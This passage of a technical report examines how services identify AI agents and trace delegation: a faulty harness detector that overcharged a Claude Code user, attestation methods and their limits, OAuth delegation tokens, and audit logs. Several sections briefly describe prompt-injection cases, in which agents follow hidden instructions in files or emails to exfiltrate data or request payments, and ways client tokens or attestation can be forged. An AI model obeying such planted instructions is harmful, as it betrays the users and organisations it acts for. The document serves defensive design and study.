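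Choudhary and colleagues had far more human sessions, but these came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to exclude bots, while the agents filled in forms and read pages. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the task. They also found the opposite error. Of four detectors that could label sessions only "human" or "bot", three mislabelled between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human. Adding "agent" as a third label eliminated these errors in their tests, though all the agent sessions came from Claude driving Chrome.

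### The HERMES.md charges

In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking tools that posed as Claude Code. From 4 April, Claude subscriptions no longer covered use through third-party harnesses such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and subscribers had to pay for that use separately. Anthropic used a detector to identify third-party harnesses and enforce this rule, but it misfired that month.

Claude Code gives its model background on the project, including recent commit messages, the short notes programmers write when they record changes in git. It placed these messages in its system prompt, where the detector looked for text associated with other harnesses. The string "HERMES.md" in a commit message was enough to trigger the detector. Everything-PR reports that the match was case-sensitive and that the affected developer was not using Hermes.

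The developer paid $200 a month for a Max subscription and found $200.98 in extra charges, although 86% of the weekly allowance remained. Claude Code kept working as usual while the charges built up. The developer found the string responsible by repeatedly splitting the commit messages and testing each part. The original bug report, number 53262 in Claude Code's public issue tracker, dates from 25 April and includes a table of triggers and a short script that reproduces the fault.

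Anthropic's support staff first said they could not compensate for "incorrect billing routing". After that reply spread online, an Anthropic employee apologised for "a bug with the third-party harness detection" and for how Claude Code added git information to the prompt. According to MindStudio, a software vendor, the employee said Anthropic was contacting affected users to give them a refund and another month's credit. Within days of the bug report, another developer described a similar fault, in which Claude Code refused work or charged extra when a recent commit mentioned OpenClaw.

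The detector treated words in the prompt as evidence of which program sent it, but some of those words came from the customer's project. A programmer may mention a harness because they are documenting it or removing it. The detector would probably have avoided this error if it had checked only the standing instructions and tool definitions.

### One million sessions

A detector without such a fault can still wrongly flag many sessions. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, and another agent drives 2% of them, or 20,000. The detector catches 95% of those, or 19,000, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000, or 9,800. About 34% of the flagged sessions therefore have no outer agent.

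False alarms are numerous because the innocent group is so much larger. If *p* is the share of sessions that another agent drives, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the innocent share of all alarms is:

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Correct alarms | False alarms | Innocent share |
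|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| Detector catches every outer agent | 20,000 | 9,800 | 33% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 19,000 | 980 | 5% |
| Outer agents drive 0.2% of sessions | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |
| Outer agents drive 20% of sessions | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

Reducing wrongful flags helps innocent users far more than catching the last few outer agents. A provider could also require a second detector to agree before acting. If the two detectors were equally accurate and their errors were independent, 18,050 correct alarms and only 98 false ones would remain. But errors are often not independent. A commit message that mentions Hermes can trigger a text detector in session after session, and it may also trigger a second detector that reads the same prompt.

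"Innocent" here means only that no other agent was driving the session. Some of the 19,000 correctly flagged sessions would be permitted use, such as running Codex from Claude Code through OpenAI's plugin. If half were permitted, only 9,500 of the 28,800 flagged sessions would break the rules.

### What a match can justify

With odds like these, a match is a reason to look further. A provider can use it to choose which accounts to review, to ask a customer what software they run, or to slow an unusual stream of requests while someone checks. A mistaken rate limit delays the customer, but a mistaken automatic charge is worse, especially if the customer has to work out what caused it, as the developer with the HERMES.md commit did.

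Fingerprints are more dependable for measuring traffic as a whole. A provider that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them. In the original example, the detector flags 2.88% of sessions, and the provider can recover the true figure of 2% by subtracting the expected false alarms and allowing for the missed agents. It then knows roughly how common outer agents are without being sure about any one account. But it has to measure the error rates on its own current traffic, since a new agent or harness can change them.

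Even a correct match identifies only the software. If the web shop's hosting service recognised company B's coding agent, it still would not know who had sent the agent or why. An intruder running the same agent with a stolen login could leave the same fingerprint.

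## Verifying the calling software by attestation

Identifying software by its fingerprint is a guess, because another program could share the same traits. Attestation gives the receiver cryptographic evidence of which software is running, and sometimes on what hardware. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) points out that an ordinary digital signature shows which key signed a record but not what state the machine was in. If someone swaps an agent's model for a cheaper one or turns off its safety filter, its records will still carry a valid signature.

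### The steps of remote attestation

The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Its *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides attestation among three main roles. The attester supplies evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party decides how to act on the result.

Suppose company C in the web-shop example wants to know whether company B's published coding agent is making a request. The attester is the machine that runs the coding agent, and C is the relying party. C can act as its own verifier or use another company. A typical exchange goes like this:

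1. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. A protected part of the attester measures the coding agent, usually by computing a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the agent's code.
3. The protected part signs the hash and the nonce with a key that the coding agent cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hash with a list of approved values, which would come from company B.
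5. Company C receives the verdict and decides whether to answer the request, limit it or refuse it.

Without the nonce, someone could record the evidence from a genuine copy and present it later on behalf of a different program. But the nonce proves only that the signing happened after the challenge. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the measurement may be much older, for example if the machine took it at start-up. Even reference code can mishandle this step, as shown by the gap in Project Veraison, an open-source verifier.

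The program that does the measuring also has to be trustworthy, so each layer of software measures the next before starting it. A computer's built-in start-up code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and the operating system can measure the coding agent. Nothing measures the start-up code, so the verifier relies on the manufacturer's assurance that it is trustworthy.

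Company C is connected to the coding agent only through the gateway, which complicates attestation. The agent could send its evidence through the gateway to C, which would pass it to a verifier. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to an employer's background check. Or the agent could first get a signed verdict from the verifier and show it to C, like a traveller with a passport. Both methods require the gateway to forward extra data, and gateways do not always forward even the identifiers that Claude Code already sends.

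After the software passes attestation, C still has to decide what it may do. C may refuse a genuine copy of B's agent because the customer has broken the usage policy, just as a company may keep a healthy laptop off its network because it belongs to someone else.

### Who could forge the evidence

Methods of attestation differ mainly in where they keep the secret behind the evidence.

| Method | Where the secret is | Who could forge the evidence | What the evidence covers |
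|---|---|---|---|
| Value computed inside the shipped program | In every copy of the program | Anyone who works out the computation | The program that sent the request |
| Device or operating-system attestation | In a security chip or another protected part of the device | Someone who defeats the chip or the trusted system software | The system that started and the programs it measured |
| Isolated hardware | In the processor | Someone who defeats the processor's protections | The code loaded into the isolated area |

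Claude Code has used the first method. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code, which revealed a token meant to distinguish the official client from imitations. According to *Claude Code's Defense in Depth*, an analysis of the leaked code, the program puts a fixed placeholder in its request, and the native networking code beneath its JavaScript overwrites it with a computed value just before sending. Anthropic's server then checks the value, according to a comment in the source, "to confirm the request came from a real Claude Code client".

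This is weak evidence because Anthropic gives every user the means to compute the value, and outsiders have reproduced the token. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device's owner often must not be able to extract or modify the signing keys, because the owner could then forge evidence. A program on an ordinary laptop can hardly meet that condition, since the owner controls the machine.

Attestation still has some value because most developers will not go to the trouble of imitating it. The analysis suggests that Anthropic may mainly want to make imitation difficult enough that imitators go elsewhere. A copied token could also matter in a contract dispute, since a company that had built one would struggle to argue that it mistook its own harness for a permitted client. But a valid token by itself is weak evidence in a decision about a particular account.

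Device attestation keeps the secret outside the program. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements and signs them with a key designed never to leave it. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) combines a TPM with Secure Boot, which lets only signed system software start, and with a Linux feature that measures programs as they load. To imitate the coding agent, an attacker would then have to defeat the chip or the system software as well as study the agent's code.

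The list of approved values becomes harder to maintain, though, because it now has to cover parts of the operating system. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments in which unexpected system updates made uncompromised machines fail the check. The experiments also revealed five vulnerabilities that could let an attacker avoid detection. Passing the check doesn't identify the user, either. According to *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026), device attestation ties a key to genuine hardware, "not to a natural person".

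These checks still depend on an operating system that is trustworthy, or at least unaltered since it started. *VET Your Agent* (2025) warns that a malicious host can substitute programs, tamper with inputs or forge outputs. Isolated hardware, also known as a trusted execution environment, is designed to address that problem. The processor isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the cloud company that runs the machine. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an AMD processor with this feature signs a report covering what it loaded at launch and any data the isolated program adds. The signing key is rooted in the chip, so a cloud operator who loads a different program cannot produce the expected report.

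### Agents and guardrails in isolated hardware

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses developers' claims that an agent's answers pass through a guardrail, a filter meant to catch unsafe or false output. Users normally have to take such claims on trust. The researchers ran an open-source guardrail and OpenClaw agents inside isolated hardware on Amazon's cloud. The hardware measures the guardrail and the code around it before the developer's agent loads, so the developer can keep the agent's design private. Each answer can come with a signed document containing this measurement and a hash of the user's message and the answer. Because the guardrail's code is public, users can compute the expected measurement themselves.

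The check detected all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, all 100 altered documents and all 100 altered answers. The guardrail and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, mostly because of encryption and the network relays that isolated hardware needs. Producing the signed document added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost about 19 cents per hour instead of about 1 cent, an 18.5-fold increase.

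The document proves only that a particular guardrail ran, and guardrails can fail. One of them, Llama Guard 3, had an F1 of only 0.56 at recognising unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can look for weaknesses in a guardrail whose code is public. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the document as proof of safety. The developer's agent also remains unmeasured, so a provider that wanted to know which harness was calling would learn only which guardrail surrounded it.

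Omega, a system that Bodea, Misono and colleagues describe in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures much more. It is built on AMD processors and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the user's input and the output about 0.2 seconds together. Attestation would therefore delay a first request that needed all four steps by almost 26 seconds, but Omega can reuse most of the results because the platform and the model seldom change. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports about 1.18 seconds to attest a processor and a graphics chip together, with its own additions accounting for about 1% of that time. The two totals are not directly comparable because EnclaveX's does not include separate measurements of a model and an agent.

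These delays seem acceptable for a long coding job, but the security of the hardware is a more serious limitation. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey attacks that recovered secrets from isolated processors through side channels, which are indirect traces such as patterns of memory access. They add that nobody has systematically studied what a language model's memory patterns reveal on such hardware. Bodea and colleagues do not claim that Omega defends against side-channel or physical attacks. The H100 reportedly loses 4% to 8% of its speed in its protected mode, but most tests used models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the slowdown on the largest models is uncertain.

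Most of this work also assumes that agents run on cloud servers, but Claude Code and Codex often run on a programmer's own computer, where the files they edit are stored. A provider that required isolated hardware would probably force many users of these tools to move their work to a cloud service.

### A genuine client with another agent at the keyboard

Suppose that company C accepts only the strongest evidence, and that company B's coding agent runs in isolated hardware exactly as B published it. Company A's assistant starts the coding agent and tells it to repair the checkout page. The verifier sends its challenge and receives a valid signature over the approved hash. C correctly concludes that a genuine copy of B's agent is making the request. But C learns nothing about A's assistant, because the assistant's order is ordinary input to the coding agent and doesn't change any code.

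Measuring the input as well would not show who typed it. C could receive a signed hash of the order, as users do in Jin and colleagues' system, but "repair the checkout page" has the same hash whether the shop owner or an agent typed it.

Sasaki and colleagues describe a similar weakness inside a single computer. An ordinary application calls a program in isolated hardware, passes it data and receives the result. If an attacker calls the genuine isolated program from a malicious application, attestation can still succeed, because it covers only the isolated part. The attacker may then alter the program's input or expose its output. C's evidence in the web shop stops at the same kind of boundary, even if nobody is malicious.

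Developers build such arrangements openly. Docker's *Coding Harnesses* documents a feature in which Docker's agent delegates programming to Claude Code, Codex or another command-line agent, while coordinating the work and applying permissions itself. *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print)*, a post on Google's developer forum, asks whether an extension for the VS Code editor complies with Google's terms. The extension starts Google's official, unmodified coding agent and leaves signing in entirely to it. Attestation would have confirmed that the client was genuine, but Google learned about the extension because its developer asked.

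Anthropic could likewise use attestation to check that products run Claude Code unmodified. This would be far better evidence than the leaked token, but it still would not show who wrote the instructions.

The outer agent's order may also come from someone else. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on the shared supercomputers that scientists use. In the attack it considers, an agent with valid credentials reads a file containing an attacker's hidden instructions, follows them, and sends confidential data out through its normal encrypted connection to its model. Every identity and permission check succeeds because the attacker has taken over an agent that already had access.

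Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a certificate or token, and not the model, the standing instructions or the intent behind the next action. This is slightly too broad, because the experimental system Omega does measure the model. They are right about intent, though, because the agent receives its next instruction after the measurement, and nobody can predict that instruction from a hash of the agent's code.

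### Attesting the layers above

The most direct remedy is to attest the caller too. Sasaki and colleagues propose a protocol in which a trusted background program measures the calling application each time it calls into the isolated hardware. The TPM signs the result, and the verifier receives evidence about both the caller and the isolated program. The isolated program also checks that the evidence came from its own machine, so a malicious caller cannot use evidence from a clean computer. The researchers evaluated the design with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. They assume that no attacker has compromised the firmware, the operating system kernel or the background program.

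To use this, Company C would need Company A to run its assistant on suitable machines and tell C the approved value for every new version. If the assistant ran on A's servers and the coding agent ran somewhere else, the check that both are on one machine would not apply, and the companies would need another way to link the two sets of evidence. C would also have to ask whether another agent was driving A's assistant.

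Each extra layer makes a complete chain of evidence less likely. If 80% of the programs at each layer could supply evidence, and the layers were independent, about 51% of three-layer stacks would have evidence for all three.

Even with complete evidence, the user would need a rule for combining it. Forough and colleagues explain that attestation normally involves one verifier and one isolated program. If agent A has checked agent B, and B has checked agent C, the user cannot automatically trust C, because that depends on what each check covered and whether B had authority to vouch for others. They list this as an open problem, and the agent protocols MCP and A2A have no built-in support for attestation.

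Experimental designs differ in how much of a chain of agents they try to cover. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a group of organisations that let requests pass between their agents. Before the first agent runs, the system compares that agent's model, tools and a hash of its standing instructions with approved values. It does not repeat the check for agents that the request reaches later, including those in other organisations. The test was a simulation that compared values within one program and produced no signed reports.

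*KNOX* (2026) goes much further. It signs a statement for each model call, each decision about an action and each sub-task that an agent hands out. It also signs the rules for the run together with the prompt from which it derived them, so that nobody can substitute more permissive rules later. But it treats the starting prompt as the user's. In the web shop, if the coding agent ran under KNOX and A's assistant wrote the prompt, the signed record would show that the agent had followed the assistant's paraphrase.

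Li and colleagues check behaviour instead. Their system, AEGIS, uses an agent's task to set limits on the files the agent may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use and the amount of data it may send. A monitor compares the agent's actions with those limits about once a second and can suspend the job. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers carried out and raised no false alarms on the ordinary jobs they tested. In one experiment, the limits alone caught 75% of attacks, and also checking for known attack patterns raised this to 100%.

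This approach works no matter who wrote the instructions, so it suits a stack with unknown layers. But it requires control of the machine and a reliable statement of the task, and company C has neither. The hosting service controls its own servers, so it could block price changes during a checkout repair if it knew what the owner had approved. Signed delegation is one way to give the service that information.

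Attestation of several layers is most practical when one organisation runs them all. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs a production system that combines short-lived certificates with standard authorisation tokens. Before issuing a certificate, such a system checks the requesting program's properties, such as which packaged version is running. Jin and colleagues' design suits another favourable case, that of a developer who wants to prove something to customers.

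Company C faces a harder case, because the maker of an outer agent may prefer to go unnoticed and supply no evidence. C then sees a genuine client with no attestation from anything above it, just as it would if the shop owner were typing. C could learn something from missing evidence only if it also required people to attest their own computers.

### Open-source and assistive software

Such a requirement would exclude many people who have done nothing wrong. Fixing one line of an open-source harness changes its hash, so the verifier will not find it on the approved list. Jin and colleagues' test detected altered guardrail code because the alteration changed the hash in the same way. The hash cannot show whether a change disabled a safeguard or corrected a spelling mistake. Large companies can register every release with every provider, but a volunteer project may not have the time, and its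 users often run versions they have compiled themselves.

Attestation itself is compatible with open code. Jin and colleagues rely on open code because users need the source to compute the measurement themselves. But if a service accepts only versions that someone has approved, the freedom to modify a program is of little use to anyone who needs that service.

A verifier strict enough to block keyboard input from unknown software could also block assistive software. Screen readers examine what other programs display, and some tools click and type for people who cannot use a mouse or keyboard. An agent that operates another agent does much the same. For some disabled people, an outer agent may be the most usable way to work with the inner one.

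Paul Wouters raised this kind of worry in 2022, when he reviewed the draft of RFC 9334, IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2022). He wrote in the review, which is recorded on the document's page, that the architecture "can be misused for bad things". He suggested a section on the subject, but was unsure what it should say and did not object to publication.

The closest precedent is Web Environment Integrity, which Google engineers proposed in 2023. It would have let a website ask a visitor's browser for a signed statement about the device and software, partly to detect bots and fraud. Critics, including Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, feared websites would turn away unfamiliar browsers and modified systems. The engineers considered withholding the statement from a small share of visits, so that websites could use it to measure fraud but could not safely refuse everyone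 who lacked it. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower version for media embedded in Android apps.

A model provider differs somewhat from the open web because it can offer more than one form of access. It could require attestation for a discounted subscription and leave its API open to any harness at the normal price. Users of modified software would then pay more but keep their access. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction based on credentials, without strong attestation. The objection is stronger when attestation is required by a bank, a public service or the only hosting company that holds a customer's files, because someone whose software fails the check may have no alternative.

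## Carrying and recording the chain of delegation

Attestation can show the hosting service which software is changing the web shop's files, but not whether the owner approved the change. To check for approval, the service needs evidence of who passed authority to whom, and with what limits. A delegation token carries this evidence with the request. An investigator can also reconstruct it later from logs, if they contain the right fields.

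### Exchanging one token for another

The shirt purchase went through because an OAuth token showed that the customer had once approved the application. Ordinary OAuth covers one user, one application and one service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it to longer chains. It lets a program that has received a token present it to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and get a new one for the next service.

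The new token can work by impersonation or by delegation. An impersonation token identifies only the user, so the service cannot tell the program from the user. A delegation token identifies both the user and the program. The coding agent in the web shop uses the owner's login, which has the same effect as impersonation.

A delegation token identifies the user in a field called "sub" (subject) and the program using the token in "act" (actor). If that program got its authority from an earlier program, the earlier one is identified in a second "act" field nested in the first. Another field, "may_act", names a program that may act for the user, so the authorization server can refuse a token exchange requested by any other program. The "scope" field lists permissions.

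Jones and colleagues allow each new token to carry fewer permissions than the last. They suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but require neither. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stricter principle, scope attenuation, under which each step may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them.

### Three tokens for the web shop

Suppose the hosting service runs an authorization server, and company A's assistant and company B's coding agent have both registered with it. The owner signs in and approves a repair to the checkout page. The tokens below are simplified. Real ones carry the issuer's signature, give times as numbers, and usually identify services by web address.

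The first token records the owner's approval. In it, "iss" is the issuer, "aud" is the audience (the service that should accept the token) and "exp" is the expiry time.

```
{
  "iss": "host-login",
  "aud": "host-login",
  "sub": "shop-owner",
  "scope": "checkout:read checkout:write checkout:publish",
  "exp": "15:00",
  "may_act": { "sub": "assistant-A" }
}
```

The assistant presents this token to the authorization server, together with a token that identifies the assistant itself. It asks for a token to send to the coding agent with the repair order, and leaves out the permission to publish:

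```
{
  "iss": "host-login",
  "aud": "coding-agent-B",
  "sub": "shop-owner",
  "scope": "checkout:read checkout:write",
  "exp": "14:30",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-A" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "coding-agent-B" }
}
```

The coding agent reads the files, finds the fault and makes another exchange, this time for permission to write the correction:

```
{
  "iss": "host-login",
  "aud": "host-files",
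  "sub": "shop-owner",
  "scope": "checkout:write",
  "exp": "14:05",
  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent-B",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-A" }
  }
}
```

The hosting service's file system can check that its own authorization server signed this third token, that the token is meant for the file system and has not expired, and that the coding agent is the current actor. It can also compare the requested change with the token's scope. It would reject an attempt to change the prices, because the token covers only the checkout page. An ordinary login would allow the same change.

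The assistant's involvement is also visible to the file system, but the file system may not use it to decide whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only". The service can log company A's name, but the standard doesn't allow it to refuse a job on the grounds that A's assistant started it.

The token does not contain the owner's actual words. It also doesn't list the gateway or company C, because neither asked for authority over the shop's files. The chain records only the parties that passed authority along, so it leaves out C even if C's model wrote every line of the correction.

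Cancelling the job may also take longer than the owner expects. An exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if the owner withdraws approval at 14:01, the third token could keep working until 14:05 unless the hosting service has added a way to pass cancellations down the chain. Short token lifetimes limit this problem, and one of the standard's examples is a token that lasts a minute.

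The example also assumes unusually precise permissions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a typical permission such as "files.read" does not express a task's purpose, which documents it concerns or when it is finished. If the hosting service offered only a general permission to write files, the third token would allow the price change.

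An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details, such as which file to edit. A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions before passing it on, without asking the issuer, and later holders cannot remove them. Either format could express "edit only this page until 14:05". But someone still has to translate the owner's request into those terms, and Surapani and colleagues consider this translation the unsolved part.

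### Binding tokens and requests to a key

An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who has a copy. This is a particular concern with agents because their tokens may pass through tool servers, other agents and logs during a single job. Encrypting each connection doesn't fully solve the problem, because the encryption ends at every relay.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) binds a token to a key. The coding agent creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The coding agent then signs each request with the private key, and the hosting service checks both the signature and the token. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the private key.

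A client can also sign its requests without an OAuth token. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an IETF standard, lets it sign chosen parts of a web request, such as the site and path, along with the time and the name of the key. Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, applies this to bots and agents. The agent's operator publishes its public keys under its own domain name, and the website uses them to check the signature.

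Signed requests suit agents that browse websites with no OAuth arrangement. They would let Amazon reliably recognise a shopping agent whose maker was willing to identify it. The signature shows which operator's key signed the request, but not which customer instructed the agent or what the customer wanted. Users could extract a private key shipped in every copy of a program, so it would be weak evidence, like Claude Code's client token.

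### Where the chain breaks

The three tokens work because the assistant, the coding agent and the hosting service all take part. If the assistant doesn't support token exchange and gives the coding agent the owner's password instead, the hosting service can identify only the owner. Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on a proposed IETF standard for auditing agents, asked how a chain should continue when one of its steps uses a cookie or an API key. The question matters for company C because the gateway authenticates to it with an API key.

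An intermediary can also take part in the chain but leave out another agent. If the coding agent gives some of its work to another company's agent and submits the result as its own, the helper never asks for a token, so it doesn't appear in the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger evidence for the steps that do appear. In the stricter versions of the design, each actor signs a statement about its own step, and each new token commits cryptographically to the steps before it. An auditor should then be able to detect whether someone removed or altered a recorded step, but not whether a helper was left out from the start, because no step was recorded for it.

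Shared credentials cause a less dramatic but probably more common failure. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. If company A used one credential for all its customers, the "sub" field would contain A's name, and repairs for hundreds of shops would look alike. Binding the token to a key would not help, because all the jobs would use the same key.

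Finally, an agent may follow an attacker's instructions even when everyone does their part correctly. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent, which handles finances, without telling it that the task was limited to reading. The payment service then accepts the second agent's valid credential.

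Narrowing permissions at each step would have prevented this payment, because the second agent would have received only permission to read. It would also prevent a hostile comment in the web shop's code from changing the prices. But the comment could still lead the coding agent to put something harmful on the checkout page, since the third token permits any edit there. In the example, though, the coding agent can't publish the page. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a person reapprove high-risk actions such as payments, deletions and deployments, but they warn that too many requests lead people to approve without much thought.

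### Why one hop works and several hops do not

With one hop, all the parties rely on the same authorization server. The shop owner already has an account with the hosting service. The service's authorization server records the approval and issues a token to a registered application, and the service's file system accepts the token. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles this case well. Newer "on behalf of" arrangements record the agent separately from the user, and another extension lets the user approve a request on a phone long after starting the job.

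The web shop's three tokens keep this advantage only because both companies registered with the hosting service. A and B might instead each run their own authorization server. The hosting service would then receive a token from B's server, based on a statement from A's server about what the owner approved. The service knows the owner but has no particular reason to trust either server. Even if it trusted them, it might not be able to tell whether B's permission to "edit" was narrower than A's permission to "repair".

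Otsuka and colleagues report that no deployed protocol can prove, at the third or fourth hop, which person authorised which agent to take a particular action. The protocols lack an issuer that the final service trusts and that can verify the person's approval, and recording a longer list of actors doesn't provide one.

Token exchange also leaves each developer to decide many details of how to record the chain. According to Prasad and colleagues, RFC 8693 permits nested actors but sets no common rules for extending, preserving or checking a chain over several exchanges. For example, it does not specify whether an actor that makes two exchanges in a row should appear twice.

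Their draft would fill this gap with six versions of the chain. In three, the final service relies on the authorization server's account of earlier steps, and in the other three it also gets the signed evidence. Within each set, the token can disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor, partly because a full chain can reveal a good deal about a person. To refuse jobs from a certain intermediary, a service would need a version that discloses that part of the chain.

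Company C is in a weaker position than the hosting service because it has no account for the shop owner. Even an unbroken chain would begin with a person C can't verify, so C would have to rely on A or the gateway to vouch for them. That might be enough to stop one customer's misuse if A supplied a hashed user identifier of the kind OpenAI recommends and the gateway forwarded it. The digital identity specialist Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can establish that an agent has authority without necessarily knowing who granted it.

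### Records for reconstructing a job

Tokens expire, and many programs don't use them, so investigators will often depend on logs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such records in 2013. Called PROV, it describes how people, software and activities produce things. One of its relations, "actedOnBehalfOf", connects a delegate to the party responsible for it and can also name the activity. The web shop would have two such entries:

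```
actedOnBehalfOf(coding-agent-B, assistant-A, checkout-repair)
actedOnBehalfOf(assistant-A, shop-owner, checkout-repair)
```

If another entry linked the changed price file to the same repair, an investigator could trace the file back to the owner. But PROV only supplies the vocabulary, so a company can write "actedOnBehalfOf" in its log without any evidence that the other party agreed. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) adds that PROV does not standardise how to bind records to a delegation or how to mark missing information.

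Many companies already use trace identifiers, codes that programs copy from one request to the next so that engineers can follow a job through many services. A trace shows which request caused another, but not which approval covered them. One approval may lead to several unconnected traces if an agent starts tasks in parallel or retries after a failure, and a single trace may contain actions that fall under different approvals.

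Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with an agent that takes five actions for one user. It reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. Each action has its own trace. The log is consistent with one job if the actions are grouped by time, two if they are grouped by tool, and five if they are grouped by trace.

The authors also prove a general version of this result. If no field in the log depends on which approval covered an action, reassigning actions from one approval to another leaves the log unchanged. With two approvals and five actions, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, or 30 if each approval covers at least one action, and nobody can tell from the log alone which is right. One of the paper's illustrations fails because the two groupings it compares contain the same three actions, but the proof does not depend on it.

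The remedy is to record the approval when the action happens. Mishra and Sharad propose a checkpoint between an agent and its tools that attaches a delegation identifier to every action. When one agent passes work to another, the record of the new delegation also names the parent delegation, so an investigator can retrieve all the related actions with one search. The checkpoint creates the identifiers itself and ties them to an authenticated user, because an agent that could choose its own identifier could blame its actions on someone else. If the checkpoint cannot determine which approval applies, it records the approval as unknown.

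### Measuring how much of a chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a log supports attribution. Both start from the true chain of responsibility for each action, listed from the program that carried it out back to the person who started the job. An investigator follows the chain in that order and stops at the first party they cannot identify from the log.

Attribution Completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log recovers the entire chain. Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of parties it recovers. Suppose the coding agent carries out five relevant actions in the web shop, and the true chain for each is coding agent, assistant, owner:

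| Action | Parties that the log identifies | Recovered depth |
|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout page | Coding agent, assistant, owner | 3 |
| Edit the checkout page | Coding agent, assistant, owner | 3 |
| Run a test payment | Coding agent, assistant | 2 |
| Edit the price file | Coding agent | 1 |
| Delete a backup | Coding agent | 1 |

Two of the five chains are complete, so Attribution Completeness is 40%. Attribution Chain Depth is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1)/5, or 2.

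Average depth can mislead on its own, because a log that always identified the coding agent and the assistant but never the owner would also have a depth of 2, with a completeness of zero. Completeness can mislead too, because the two chains recovered here belong to the actions least likely to cause a dispute.

Neither measure counts information beyond a gap in the chain. The hosting service may be able to identify both the coding agent and the owner's account, but if it can't identify the assistant between them, the recovered depth is 1. This is strict but reasonable, because the service cannot show how authority passed from the owner to the coding agent. A tester also has to know the true chain to calculate either measure, so the measures suit controlled tests better than investigations where the chain is disputed.

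### Tests of better records

Mishra and Sharad tested how badly existing methods perform without a delegation identifier. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and ran each of three kinds of job 3,000 times, with three to seven tools per job. Between 10% and 40% of users had more than one delegation running at a time, and 60% to 80% of events carried trace identifiers. The table shows how much of a delegation an investigator could recover by grouping events by trace.

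| Simulated job | Median share of events recovered | Median number of unconnected pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel tasks across several tools | 6% | 35 |
| Several cooperating agents | 100% | 1 |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 4% | 55 |

The result for cooperating agents was perfect because each delegation in that part of the simulation produced one connected trace. The authors call this a coincidence, so the result does not show that traces handle delegation between agents well.

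Grouping events that occurred close together recovered all of a typical delegation's events. But measuring only the share of events recovered doesn't penalise a method for including events from other delegations, so putting the entire log in one group would also get a perfect score. The researchers measured ambiguity separately, but the paper's text and its results table list some of the same figures under different methods.

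The proposed system correctly attributed every event that passed through its checkpoint. The checkpoint labels each event with the correct delegation, so this result follows from the design, and the experiment is really a test of the alternatives. The simulation routed only 80% of tool calls through the checkpoint, and the system could not attribute the rest.

In a smaller trial with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the identifiers and related fields added 247 bytes to each event, an increase of about 72%. They added less than 0.3 milliseconds of delay for 95% of calls. Searches ran about as fast as before but were much easier to write, requiring 1 to 3 operations instead of 5 to 14. The authors expect higher overhead in large deployments.

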